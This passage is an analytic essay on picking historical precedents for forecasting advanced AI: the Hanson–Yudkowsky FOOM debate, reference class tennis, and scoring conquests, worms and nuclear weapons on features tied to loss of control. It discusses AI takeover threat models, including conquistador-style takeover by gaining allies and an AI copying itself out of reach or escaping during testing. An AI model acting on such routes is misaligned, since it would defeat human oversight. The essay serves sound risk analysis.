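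Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI. He cared about how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its ability to improve, which he thought explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson's explanation and Yudkowsky's both fit what happened to Engelbart. The case counts against a sudden AI takeover if Hanson is right, but hardly bears on one if Yudkowsky is. So they had to settle why Engelbart failed before either could use him as a precedent.

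### Cases from the same process

Yudkowsky argues that past cases predict a new one only if a similar causal process produced them all. He set out this criterion in a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), which starts from an argument in Plato's *Phaedo*. The argument is that sleep comes from waking and waking from sleep, so if death comes from life, life must also come from death. In Yudkowsky's version, Plato uses the outside view to defend this argument. When his opponent Phaecrinon objects that dying is different from falling asleep, Plato answers that people who are late with their textbooks also insist their case is different.

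Phaecrinon replies that textbook projects come from "a structurally similar causal generator" and so run into the same sort of delays. Death and sleep share no such process. One could just as well compare life to a candle, which burns down and doesn't light again the next day. Plato finds it self-evident that life belongs with the cyclical processes, and neither can test which resemblance matters more. Phaecrinon says that if they argued about what happens inside a living thing, they would at least be making testable claims. Yudkowsky ends with a good reply from Plato, that two people who agree on a mechanism may both be wrong about it, and that a crude comparison might still have predicted better.

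In a later post, Yudkowsky argued that the right forecasting method depends on the situation. Engineers could plot the first moon rocket's course before launch because they understood the parts precisely. For familiar tasks such as Christmas shopping, he recommended the outside view. When the underlying causes change, he thought that neither method works and that forecasters can use only what he called the *weak inside view*, which means picturing the causal process and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions where the considerations overwhelmingly favor one side.

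His example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2008 he accepted extending the trend to 2015, since human engineers would still be designing the chips. But he objected to extending it past the point where machines that think a million times faster than people take over the engineering, because the trend depended partly on how fast engineers think. He was confident that progress would speed up, but he did not claim to know by how much, or even whether it would stay exponential.

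This requires causal similarity, which explains why Kahneman's textbook project was an easy case. The requirement is harder to apply than it looks because forecasters often don't know whether two outcomes come from the same process, which is the extrapolator's circle again. A constant process also doesn't guarantee a constant trend. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that house prices rose for a long time and then fell, without any great change in how the housing market works.

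It is also unclear when the considerations are lopsided enough. Faster engineers should mean faster progress, but each generation of chips is harder to design than the last, and engineers already use more computing power just to keep up the old pace. A millionfold increase in engineers' speed would probably outweigh the added difficulty, but reasonable people could disagree about a tenfold increase. Yudkowsky also admitted that he could not think of a historical case in which someone had tested the weak inside view against a simple extrapolation and the two had disagreed. His method therefore had no track record, and he was recommending it for problems where the usual method's track record does not apply.

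### Abstractions tested on nearby problems

In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), Hanson rejected the division of features into deep and superficial, arguing that similarity depends on the purpose of the comparison. Working out how hard a hammer strikes requires its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil, but to see that nobody should hold it up in a thunderstorm, one needs to know only that it is long and conducts electricity. A mask with the same texture and colors is a good match for the hammer if someone is choosing wall decorations, but not if they are packing a tool kit. Each of these descriptions is an *abstraction*, which keeps some details and ignores the rest, and a good abstraction keeps the details that its purpose requires.

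For AI he proposed the abstractions that economists use to study innovation and growth. In those terms, he said, the arrival of humans, farming and industry are relevantly similar to one another and to the creation of machine minds. Each brought faster growth after a long period at a steadier rate. Yudkowsky later summarized the numbers behind this claim. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy first doubled in 58 years and now doubles in about 15.

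The doubling time therefore fell by a factor of about 150 with the arrival of humans, 270 with farming and nearly 60 with industry, comparing the farming rate with today's. Dividing 15 years by those three factors gives a next doubling time of between three weeks and three months. Hanson's estimate was a week to a month. The series has only three such factors, and the quantity that doubles changes from brain size to population to economic output. Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

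He argued more generally that it is "easy, way too easy" to invent new mechanisms and theories, so people should first try them on problems where there is plenty of data, and trust them on unfamiliar problems only if they have worked on familiar ones. For example, if an astronomer explains the great voids in the distant universe by a new kind of matter, the next step is to look for that matter nearby. Hundreds of researchers had spent decades testing the abstractions of growth economics against data and against each other, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his ideas about self-improvement largely by himself, and few others had used them.

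This is a serious objection to the weak inside view. As with the coin-flip features, anyone who searches through enough mechanisms will find one that fits by luck, and a plausible story about how an AI would improve itself is easy to invent. Hanson made the same point about business plans that forecast slow sales followed by sudden, explosive growth. New ventures almost always have a coherent story about why that will happen, but very few million-dollar investments return billions.

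### What counts as tested

Yudkowsky asked how Hanson's rule would have worked before humans existed, when an observer using only ideas tested by then would have had to predict the effects of human intelligence without having seen it. Hanson replied that it was hard to say what evidence such an observer would have had, and that some might not have had enough to make decent predictions. This concession matters because the dispute is about the arrival of a new kind of mind, but it doesn't show that an observer with new theories would have done better.

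Yudkowsky's next objection was that the same data can fit several abstractions. His example was a theory from growth economics in which people produce new ideas by combining old ones. If they combine them three at a time, N existing ideas allow N! / (3!(N − 3)!) combinations, which is 120 for ten ideas and 161,700 for a hundred. The theory concludes that there will always be more ideas than people to explore them. But any other theory with that conclusion would fit the growth figures equally well, so the figures do not test the claim about combining. This doesn't matter to economists who use the theory for ordinary economies, but it matters for predicting how fast machines would produce ideas, because that depends on where ideas come from.

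The same problem affects Moore's law. One can describe it as growth in computing power over time, as a return on rising investment, or as the product of researchers who think at a certain speed. All three descriptions fit the past equally well because investment grew over time while researchers kept thinking at human speed. Their predictions would differ if the researchers were AI systems running on the latest chips.

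When Yudkowsky asked which tested abstraction covered that situation, Hanson pointed to his own paper, which used one of the simplest standard growth models. Yudkowsky objected that it left out minds that think faster than people. Hanson answered that economists normally treat labor as a single quantity, combining the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. But a hundred researchers working for a year are not the same as one working for a hundred years, because much research has to build on earlier results. Hanson allowed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers differently, but the term this would add to the tested model was itself untested and was the one they were arguing about.

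Yudkowsky asked how many new terms one can add to an old equation before it no longer counts as tested. Without a rule for this, a person can accept the additions that lead to the answer they want and reject the rest. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a later blog post, makes a similar point about where the growth series applies. A nuclear explosion that wrecked the world economy would end the industrial era in minutes, which no earlier transition did, but nobody thinks the series shows that such an explosion is unlikely. The post suggests that one can learn when to set the series aside only by cheating, presumably by thinking first about how bombs work.

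### Where the class boundary comes from

The central objection to Hanson is that he had to use causal reasoning to choose his reference class. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, complains that using a single word for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI nearly settles the argument. Anyone who calls them all "singularities" has already assumed that they belong together for prediction.

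Yudkowsky returned to the hammer example. Hanson had said that how hard a tool is to carry depends on its volume and mass. But a thin pin ten feet long has little of either and would be a great nuisance in a tool kit. The pin makes it obvious that shape matters too, and people see this by picturing themselves trying to pack it. The list of relevant features therefore came from a mental model of carrying things. Yudkowsky argued that a forecaster uses an inside view to choose the reference class, and only then uses an outside view to make the forecast.

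There are also two ways to predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. One is to note that other people who drank it died. The other is to know that hemlock contains coniine, which disrupts the junctions between nerves and muscles, and that Socrates has the usual kind of junctions. Someone who knew enough chemistry could use the second method even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. Yudkowsky thought predictions about AI should be made this way, although nobody in 2008 knew as much about how future AI would work as chemists know about coniine.

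Hanson denied that his class was an arbitrary list of past events. He saw the distinctive feature of Yudkowsky's scenario as a sudden speedup, caused by a wider channel through which growth feeds back into further growth, and economists had studied such systems for decades. He also pointed out that everyone has to understand new things using ideas from old ones. This is true of causal models too, since the chemist knows what coniine does because of experience with other molecules.

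Yudkowsky's objection seems correct, and it matches Pearl and Bareinboim's finding that nobody can draw a selection diagram from outcomes alone. But it doesn't refute Hanson. He can admit that he chose growth economics on causal grounds and still maintain that those grounds have been tested more. He can't, however, present the growth series as a neutral record to consult before forming any theory. The testing also comes from economies where people do the research, a condition that AI might remove.

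The two men came closest to agreement when Hanson directly listed the causal factors that determine how far the best competitor in a field gets ahead of the rest. These included how much earlier wins help a competitor win again, whether quality depends on a few crucial choices or many small ones, and how easily rivals learn from one another. When farming and industry appeared, the pioneers gained much less over their neighbors than humans had gained over chimpanzees. Hanson attributed this mainly to leaks of information, since other people could copy a farmer's methods but chimpanzees could not copy human thought. He therefore expected the next jump to be worldwide unless the barriers to sharing information were more like those between humans and chimpanzees.

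Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added some of his own, including the speed of feedback. He also argued that it would be hard for AI systems with different designs to exchange what they had learned, just as the AI programs of 2008 shared very little. People could investigate the remaining question of how easily one AI developer's progress spreads to others. This question had not arisen from the growth series, because doubling times don't show which groups grew.

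Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed that each side write down a curve for the return on investment in cognitive work and say which past observations would prove it wrong. As a simple illustration, suppose a system's ability c grows at a rate proportional to c raised to the power k. If k is 1, ability doubles at regular intervals. If k is 1.5, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, and growth soon becomes explosive. If k is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41 percent longer than the one before. Yudkowsky listed the evolution of human ancestors, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs as evidence people had cited about such returns. The two sides would still disagree about which of these records best indicates k for a self-improving AI, but they would be disagreeing about the value of a number.

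### Reference class tennis and the dissimilarity test

The dispute resumed in 2010, when a LessWrong user called taw dismissed the idea of a coming *singularity*, which Yudkowsky took to mean an AI rapidly improving itself. Taw classed it with beliefs in the arrival of a new world, good or evil, and said such beliefs had a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, compared this class with Hanson's class of growth transitions and called the problem "reference class tennis". He said that if he had to play, he would choose the major changes in how improvement happens, citing the origin of life and the point at which human design began to do what only evolution had done before. He would conclude from these precedents that people who expect things to go on much as before end up looking far too conservative.

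One reference class predicts no singularity, another a worldwide acceleration, and the third a sudden break by one system. Yudkowsky complained that people would have a ready-made explanation for any of these outcomes. If AI took off suddenly, they would say it was like the origin of life, and if nothing happened, they would say it was like the prophecies of the apocalypse. Nobody could have used those explanations beforehand to decide which class was right.

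He thought forecasters were claiming support from experiments on a different kind of problem, such as predictions about a student's next essay, which is much like the earlier ones. His third criterion, the *dissimilarity test*, comes from this objection. Under this test, an outside view is appropriate when the new case differs from the past cases no more than they differ from one another. If it differs more, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy, however many past cases there are.

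To illustrate the test with invented scores, suppose a forecaster rates three technologies and advanced AI from 0 to 1 on economic scope (how much of the economy they affect) and autonomy. Steam gets (0.8, 0), electricity (0.9, 0), computing (0.9, 0.2) and AI (0.88, 0.8). The distance between two cases is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their scores. For AI and computing, this is √(0.02² + 0.6²), or 0.60. The average distance among the three technologies is 0.17, while the average distance from AI to them is 0.73, so AI does not belong in the class.

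But a forecaster who sees no reason to consider autonomy will leave it out. The technologies are then 0.07 apart on average and AI is only 0.04 from them, so AI is closer to them than some of them are to each other. Giving autonomy very little weight would have the same effect. Both forecasters have applied the test correctly, but they disagree about whether autonomy affects the outcome, which the test doesn't measure.

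| Features and members | Average distance between members | Average distance from AI to members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and autonomy, three technologies | 0.17 | 0.73 | AI excluded |
| Scope only, three technologies | 0.07 | 0.04 | AI admitted |
| Scope and autonomy, three technologies and two conquests | 0.62 | 0.55 | AI admitted |

The last row shows a second problem. If the forecaster adds two conquests, each scored (0.7, 1), the members differ so much from one another that AI easily qualifies, even though the forecaster has kept both features. A class of dissimilar members is easier to qualify for than a coherent one, but its base rate is less informative because it averages the results of unlike processes. Such a class would fail Salmon's homogeneity criterion.

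The test can also be too strict. If the class had contained only steam and electricity, which are 0.1 apart, computing would have failed it, because its average distance from them is 0.21. Every new technology has something unusual about it, and a forecaster who had refused to learn about computing from electricity would have ignored useful evidence.

Hanson replied that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Even the easy cases involve some judgment, since this year's Christmas shopping differs a little from last year's, and someone has to decide that the difference doesn't matter. On this view, the test measures how much a new case differs from past ones, and when the difference is large, forecasters should be less confident rather than make no forecast. That seems right, and it is one reason for combining several classes, as Luke Muehlhauser later proposed. But Yudkowsky's worry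 remains, because forecasters must still choose which features to compare when deciding how much to lower their confidence.

Hanson also objected that he had never tried to end the discussion, since he had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and offered much more than one projection. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually try to end discussion, but said the original post about the growth series had treated further argument as a sign of wanting to show off. In the same thread, Hanson said past contacts between peoples gave the obvious outside view of what contact with aliens would be like. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying one could equally plot how contacts became more peaceful as technology advanced, and extend the line to very peaceful aliens.

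### The comparison with Google Maps

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compared advanced AI to Google Maps, which works out a route but lets the driver decide whether to follow it. Karnofsky suggested that developers might build advanced AI as a similar tool, which would give advice and leave people to act. Yudkowsky called this reference class tennis. A powerful AI would differ from Google Maps far more than Google Maps differs from Yelp, a site for finding restaurants, and plenty of software doesn't give advice at all. Karnofsky might therefore have picked the class to suit his conclusion.

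The objection has the same gap as the example with steam and electricity. A powerful AI and Google Maps differ enormously in ability, but Karnofsky was comparing who acts on the output, and the two could be identical in that respect if developers built the AI that way. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about what developers will build, and better evidence about what would happen if they built advisers. Someone would still have to show that users stay in control when they take advice from a system much more capable than they are, which directions from Google Maps don't test.

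By 2012 Yudkowsky was using the term "reference class tennis" more harshly than before. He described a player as someone who relies on a class that the new case plainly doesn't fit and treats it as a reason to stop listening. This is a real fault, but a critic can only accuse someone of it after deciding that their class is a bad one, so the accusation doesn't help two people who disagree about that.

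### Checking the old predictions

Enough time has passed to compare the debate's predictions with events. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review, does this for predictions made between 2008 and 2013. It uses only the text of the collected debate, so that the reviewer can't pick convenient remarks from elsewhere, and considers only predictions on which strong evidence has since appeared.

Neither Hanson's nor Yudkowsky's method led him to the route that AI took. Hanson guessed that computer emulations of human brains would come before AI that people programmed directly, because trends suggested emulation in two to six decades and most older AI researchers thought success by programming was many decades away. No one has emulated a human brain, but AI systems with broad abilities are in everyday use. Yudkowsky thought the likelier path was a program that improved itself past its makers.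 He thought it less likely that researchers would push a system smoothly up to average human ability without the system having any insight into how it worked, and said that such an outcome would count against him to some degree. For most of the time since then, developers have made progress by training larger systems with more computing power, which is closer to the path he thought less likely.

Yudkowsky later wrote that general ability had required much simpler designs than he expected. He took this to show that events had gone even further in his direction than he had argued, because ability could grow quickly without self-improvement. This is a fair point about speed, but he had expected self-improvement to be the mechanism, and a weak inside view is only as reliable as the mechanism it assumes. The record does not vindicate Hanson's rule either, because he projected emulation from a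 familiar trend, which is the method he preferred to new theories. Counting correct predictions also could not isolate the effect of each man's criteria for choosing precedents, because both held many other beliefs.

### Human evolution as a precedent for training

One prediction based on human evolution is that AI ability may jump suddenly, as human ability did when humans pulled away from other apes. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that the human jump came from culture. Earlier animals learned a great deal in their lifetimes, but nearly all of it was lost when they died. Once people could pass on what they had learned, knowledge accumulated across generations. Pope argued that AI training has no such loss to overcome, because each update to a model builds on the previous ones and the model learns from human writing from the start.

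This reasoning applies the same-generator criterion. In a conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo likewise said that the argument from human evolution had persuaded him until he thought about the role of culture. Yudkowsky replied that AI also has advantages that humans lacked. For example, developers can run more and more of an AI, while people can't enlarge a brain or join several together. Those advantages may be a good reason to expect a jump, but the expectation then rests on facts about AI and no longer on the human precedent. Another possible reply is that AI systems may later acquire a counterpart to culture, if they begin to leave tools and knowledge for their successors.

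The other prediction is that training may produce goals its designers didn't intend. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favored human ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants like sweetness so much that they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Pope's point about culture weakens this argument less, because selection produced the taste for sweetness long before artificial sweeteners existed. A more relevant difference is that developers can choose the training data, test the result and train it again, whereas natural selection had no aim and corrected nothing in advance. How much that helps depends on whether testing reveals an unwanted goal, and the taste for sweetness looked harmless while nearly everything sweet was also nourishing.

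## Historical comparisons: the features a precedent is asked to share

One author may use several precedents for AI and choose each for a different feature. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology because failures of either could be catastrophic and irreversible, and to the Industrial Revolution because both reorganize work. It also compares AI to personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, because each automated something new and put it in the hands of ordinary people. All three comparisons may be sound, but only the first has much to do with losing control.

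For that outcome, writers mostly appeal to five features: agency, a capability gap, replicability, speed and low dependence on human cooperation. To compare past cases on these features, forecasters need definitions clear enough that two people could score the same case the same way. The *newcomer* is the new thing or group, such as an AI system, a machine or an invading army, and the *incumbents* are the people who stand to lose control to it.

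### Agency

Agency is choosing actions to pursue goals over many steps without instructions for each one. A newcomer scores yes if it picks its own intermediate steps and tries others when those fail, as a general does but a steam engine doesn't. Agency raises the chance of losing control because an agent can work around attempts to stop it. For example, an agent may look for a way out of a fenced area, whereas a faulty machine would stay inside.

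*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list by the research group AI Impacts, includes the argument that capable AI agents with the wrong goals would come to control the future. It says Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom have discussed this argument favorably. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes AI from earlier weapons by its agency, since those weapons changed only what people could do, while AI also affects the decision about what to do.

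A good objection on the AI Impacts list is that the argument seems to apply to corporations too, since they pursue goals for decades and can do far more than any individual. Anyone who makes the argument therefore has to explain why corporations don't threaten humanity's survival. One reply is that corporations consist of people, who can quit, refuse orders or report wrongdoing. That may well be right, but it implies that corporations are safe because they depend on human cooperation, and that agency is dangerous mainly in new agents that don't depend on it.

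A score for agency also leaves out what the agent wants. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a forum post, points out that natural selection gave humans reasons to seek dominance, which AI systems won't necessarily share. People could also lose control to something with no goals of its own. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes how countries might bring AI into decisions about war because they fear the other side is doing so. If events then move too fast for anyone to check the system's advice, the system is in effect making the decisions, even if it only answers questions.

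### The capability gap

The capability gap is how far the newcomer exceeds the incumbents in the abilities that decide the outcome. For loss of control, these probably include fighting, planning and persuading. A newcomer scores yes if it usually wins individual contests against opponents with several times its numbers or resources. The score has to come from individual contests, because a forecaster who infers the gap from the final result will always conclude that the more capable side won.

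A more capable newcomer can find moves that the incumbents didn't expect and so didn't block. According to the *second species argument*, humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, so something that surpassed humans at both could dominate humans. AI Impacts lists Joe Carlsmith, Ngo, Stuart Russell and Bostrom among those who have discussed the argument favorably. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the gap in capability as close to decisive. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

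AI Impacts offers counterexamples of varying strength. It notes that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't clearly dominate them, which is weak evidence because elephants have little use for power over beetles. It also notes that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today without wiping them out, and that most colonized countries eventually became independent. That is a good reason to doubt that a capability gap leads to extinction, but colonized people still lost control, often for generations. AI Impacts also suggests on its wiki that human dominance may come from communication and stored culture instead of individual intelligence, much as Pope argued. If so, an AI smarter than any one person might still be weaker than humanity as a whole.

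The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that talk of "intelligence" conflates capability, which is what a system can do, with power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a blog post, describes this as central to their disagreement with people who fear superintelligence, who expect more capable systems to become more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation determine how much power a capable system gets.

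The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that even a small advantage can be enough for a takeover. His AI Impacts article, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, considers three Iberian commanders of the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168, and each overthrew an empire of millions. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo concludes that the conquerors' technology and cunning were better than their opponents', but not by much.

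If he is right, a useful precedent doesn't need as large a gap as AI will have. As long as a larger gap never helps the incumbents, a newcomer that won with a small advantage would also have won with a large one, so the conquests would be evidence about AI even if AI's advantage were far greater. The same reasoning doesn't apply to failed conquests. If the Aztecs had driven Cortés out for good, that would be poor evidence that people could hold off a much more capable newcomer.

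A reader commented on the post that the conquests succeeded mainly because of Old World diseases, above all smallpox. The reader pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to those diseases and Europeans made no comparable conquests until the late nineteenth century. If so, resistance to disease decided the outcome, and the conquests are a poor precedent for a newcomer that relies on strategy. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but took this back after reading three history books. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without a plague. But Afonso wanted only ports, and disease helped both of the commanders who toppled whole empires.

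### Replicability

Replicability is how cheaply and exactly people can copy the newcomer, or the newcomer can copy itself. A forecaster might score this feature "yes" if a working copy costs less than a hundredth as much as the original and takes less than a day to make, though these cutoffs are invented. Cheap copying lets a newcomer multiply quickly, and people who want to stop it have to find every copy.

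Makrehchi thinks the key difference between AI and nuclear technology is how fast AI can spread. Nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, but other people can cheaply copy an AI model once someone releases its *weights* (the numbers it learned in training). So he worries that treaties, which worked for arms control, may be too slow for AI.

Incumbents can use copies too, which is partly why Hanson expected no competitor to get far ahead. Exact copies also share weaknesses, so a patch that blocks one copy of a computer worm blocks every identical copy, and developers who test one copy of a model learn about all the others. But a flaw that the tests miss will also be in every copy. Each copy also needs a computer to run on, so a newcomer can run only as many copies as it can get hardware for.

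### Speed

Speed is how fast the newcomer acts or improves compared with how fast the incumbents can respond. The score is yes if the newcomer can complete a decisive step before the incumbents notice, agree on a response and carry it out. Suppose, for illustration, that a system needs three days to copy itself out of reach, and the people running it need two weeks to detect the attempt and shut it down. Even a sensible response would come eleven days late. If they needed only one day, they could stop the same system in time.

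Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, treat speed as a separate route to losing control. They quote Carlsmith's worry that highly capable agents could arrive soon after the first serious warnings, leaving people little time to act on what they had learned.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed of AI research matters much less than it seems. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, they distinguish between invention, innovation (turning an invention into useful products) and diffusion (the spread of those products through society). A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the major economic and social effects of AI to take decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*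 adds that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene.

Slow adoption would plausibly delay harm that comes through products. But it wouldn't delay harm from a system that escaped from its developer's computers during testing, before anyone deployed it. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* also argues that the profit motive and the race between the United States and China will shorten the usual delays.

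Slow change can also end in loss of control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another blog post, objects to inferring that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects will arrive gradually. The other human species disappeared even though the process took thousands of years. Fast change is harder to correct, but people can correct slow change only if they recognize the problem and can act on it.

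### Dependence on human cooperation

Dependence on human cooperation is how much the newcomer needs people to build, run, supply or obey it. In many precedents the newcomers were people, so for those cases it means how much they needed the incumbents. Dependence is low if the newcomer could carry on for a year without the incumbents' help. Otherwise, the incumbents could stop the newcomer by withholding that help.

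Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on this feature. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and Wladawsky-Berger reports that they expect people's work to consist increasingly of working with AI and controlling it. Industrialization is a natural precedent, because machines replaced muscles and people moved on to work that needed their brains. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a forum post, asks what role would remain for people once machines replace brain power as well. The post is about jobs, but the same question applies to control, because people stayed in charge of earlier machines partly because no machine could do the managing.

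Kokotajlo's cases suggest that incumbents can lose even when the newcomer depends on them. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so about 99 percent of his army came from the peoples that Spain would later rule. The allies could have stopped him by refusing to fight, but they resented Aztec rule, and the Spanish broke their treaties with them only after the Aztecs had lost.

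In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes a takeover as a diplomatic process. The newcomer persuades some people to obey it, defeats one rival at a time and uses the allies it gains from each victory in the next fight. A commenter adds that the Spanish mostly left local power structures in place at first and governed through them. For AI, Kokotajlo imagines a group of people with AI advisers defeating everyone else, and the advisers then becoming the real rulers. The newcomer's dependence on the incumbents protects them only if enough of them refuse to cooperate at the same time.

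Another commenter asked why, if each conquest makes the next one easier, no empire ever covered the whole world. Others replied that distance, language barriers and weakening loyalty make large empires hard to hold, and one put the limit for premodern empires at roughly 60 million people. AI systems can communicate across the world almost instantly and in many languages, so some of these limits might not apply to them. A forecaster who used the conquests as a precedent for AI would have to decide which limits still apply.

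### Scoring five precedents

The table below gives rough scores for five precedents. A yes in any column means the precedent had a feature that would make AI more dangerous, so a yes in the last column means dependence was low.

| Precedent | Agency | Capability gap | Replicability | Speed | Low dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iberian conquests in the Americas | Yes: commanders made and revised their own plans | Yes: they often won while outnumbered | No: Spain had to find and ship every extra soldier | No: the Aztecs had two years to respond | No: local allies did most of the fighting |
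| Replacement of other human species | Yes: people pursued goals, though probably nobody planned the replacement | Yes, but doubtful: much of the evidence is who survived | No: a child takes many years to grow up | No: it took thousands of years | Yes: modern humans could live without the others' help |
| Industrialization | No: machines did what their operators set them to do | No: machines outdid muscles but not planning | No: each machine took materials and labor | No: it spread over decades | No: people built, fueled and ran the machines |
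| Nuclear weapons | No: people decide whether to launch them | Yes: one bomb can destroy a city | No: they require rare materials and large plants | Yes: a missile can arrive within about half an hour | No: people build, maintain and launch them |
| Self-spreading computer worms | No: a worm repeats a fixed routine | No: it can't devise a way around a patch | Yes: it copies itself exactly at almost no cost | Yes: it can cross the world within hours | Yes, but doubtful: it spreads without permission, but on computers that people keep running |

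None of the five cases has every feature. The incumbents lost control in the first two and have kept it so far in the other three, though this depends on whose control counts. Makrehchi argues that even very disruptive changes became governable, and lists the contact between Europe and the Americas after 1492 among the shocks that states and markets eventually absorbed, although the Aztec and Inca states did not survive that contact.

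*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) offers Stuxnet, a worm that reportedly ruined about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, as a precedent for cyberattacks by AI. People built Stuxnet to sabotage that kind of target, so the damage was deliberate misuse, not loss of control.

Different rules pick out different precedents from the same table:

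| Rule | Precedents that pass | Cases in which the incumbents lost control |
|---|---|---|
| All five features | None | No base rate |
| Any three features | Other human species, worms | 1 of 2 |
| Agency required | Conquests, other human species | 2 of 2 |
| Speed required | Nuclear weapons, worms | 0 of 2 |
| Any three, leaving out agency or the capability gap | Worms | 0 of 1 |
| Any three, leaving out replicability or speed | Other human species | 1 of 1 |
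| Any three, leaving out dependence | None | No base rate |

The "any three" rule admits two cases that share only low dependence. Modern humans' replacement of the other human species took thousands of years and ended with those species gone, while a computer worm outbreak takes hours and ends with a software update. The base rate under this rule is also sensitive to the two doubtful scores. If modern humans had no real capability gap over the other species, only worms pass and the base rate falls to zero. If worms do depend on people, only the other human species case passes and the base rate rises to 100 percent. Leaving out one feature changes the base rate just as much.

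There are 31 ways to choose one or more of the five features and require a precedent to share all of those chosen. Seventeen of these rules admit no precedent. Of the other fourteen, five admit only cases in which the incumbents lost control, seven only cases in which they kept it, and two both kinds. A forecaster who knows how the cases ended can therefore find a reasonable-sounding rule to support either answer.

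In this table, agency perfectly separates the cases in which control was lost from the rest. This is weak evidence that agency matters, because a table filled in by coin flips would have about a 28 percent chance of containing at least one feature that separates them perfectly. The better argument for requiring agency is causal. A nuclear weapon has enormous destructive power, but people decide whether to use it, and making the weapon cheaper to copy would increase misuse without taking that decision away from them. Counting features misses this because a missing feature only lowers the score by a point, even when the other features have little effect without it.

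Adding more cases to the table isn't straightforward. Kokotajlo denies that he picked his conquests to fit a pattern, since he predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a third such commander and then found Afonso. That is some evidence of a pattern, but we can't learn how often conquerors failed by searching for successful ones. When someone asked about failures after his talk, Kokotajlo recalled perhaps six to twelve parties that wandered around the Americas and starved, and said there had probably been failed attempts to conquer India. A forecaster would have to decide whether an expedition that starved without ever meeting an empire counts as a failed conquest.

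### What AI itself would score

These rules assume that advanced AI has all five features, but a precedent should match AI's actual value on each feature. People dispute those values, although measurements can help determine them for current systems.

Someone persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor might score AI yes on replicability only. On this view, AI is an easily copied tool that spreads slowly through the economy, has no decisive advantage over people and needs them to run it. Industrialization, which matched AI on none of the five features when AI was scored yes on all of them, would now match it on four. Worms would match on three, the conquests and nuclear weapons on two, and the other human species on one. Industrialization would go from the worst precedent to the best solely because AI was scored differently.

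A forecaster's choice of precedent can restate a view about AI that they already hold. Prospect reports that Narayanan expects AI to be as transformative as electricity or the internet, and remarks that neither created a new species. People who think of advanced AI as something like a new species would reject both precedents for that reason.

### MIRI's study of policy-makers

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wanted to know how well policy-makers would handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and the researcher Jonah Sinick wrote down criteria for choosing precedents and applied them to several cases. *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* summarizes their initial findings. MIRI had promised in advance to publish their whole email exchange with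 only minor editing, so readers could see how the criteria developed. The second email already explains the criteria, which gives some protection against choosing features to suit the results, though Sinick and Muehlhauser knew roughly how the famous cases had ended.

They chose six features and compared several cases with AGI on them. The results for two of the cases were as follows.

| Feature of AGI | 2008 financial crisis | Eradication of smallpox |
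|---|---|---|
| It may become a threat at an unpredictable time | Similar, though crises recur with some regularity | Different: smallpox was thousands of years old |
| The world will have little experience with it | Different: unprecedented only in degree | Partly: several nations had already eliminated smallpox |
| A good outcome may require hard global coordination | Fairly similar, but mostly within one country | Similar, but of a different kind |
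| Preparation may take careful work in advance | Not determined | Partly: most of the work came before the campaign |
| Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve it | Mixed: some key figures received large bonuses | Some incentive: nations could stop paying for vaccination |
| Failure would be a global disaster | Smaller, but closer than the other cases | Similar: about 2 million deaths a year by 1966 |

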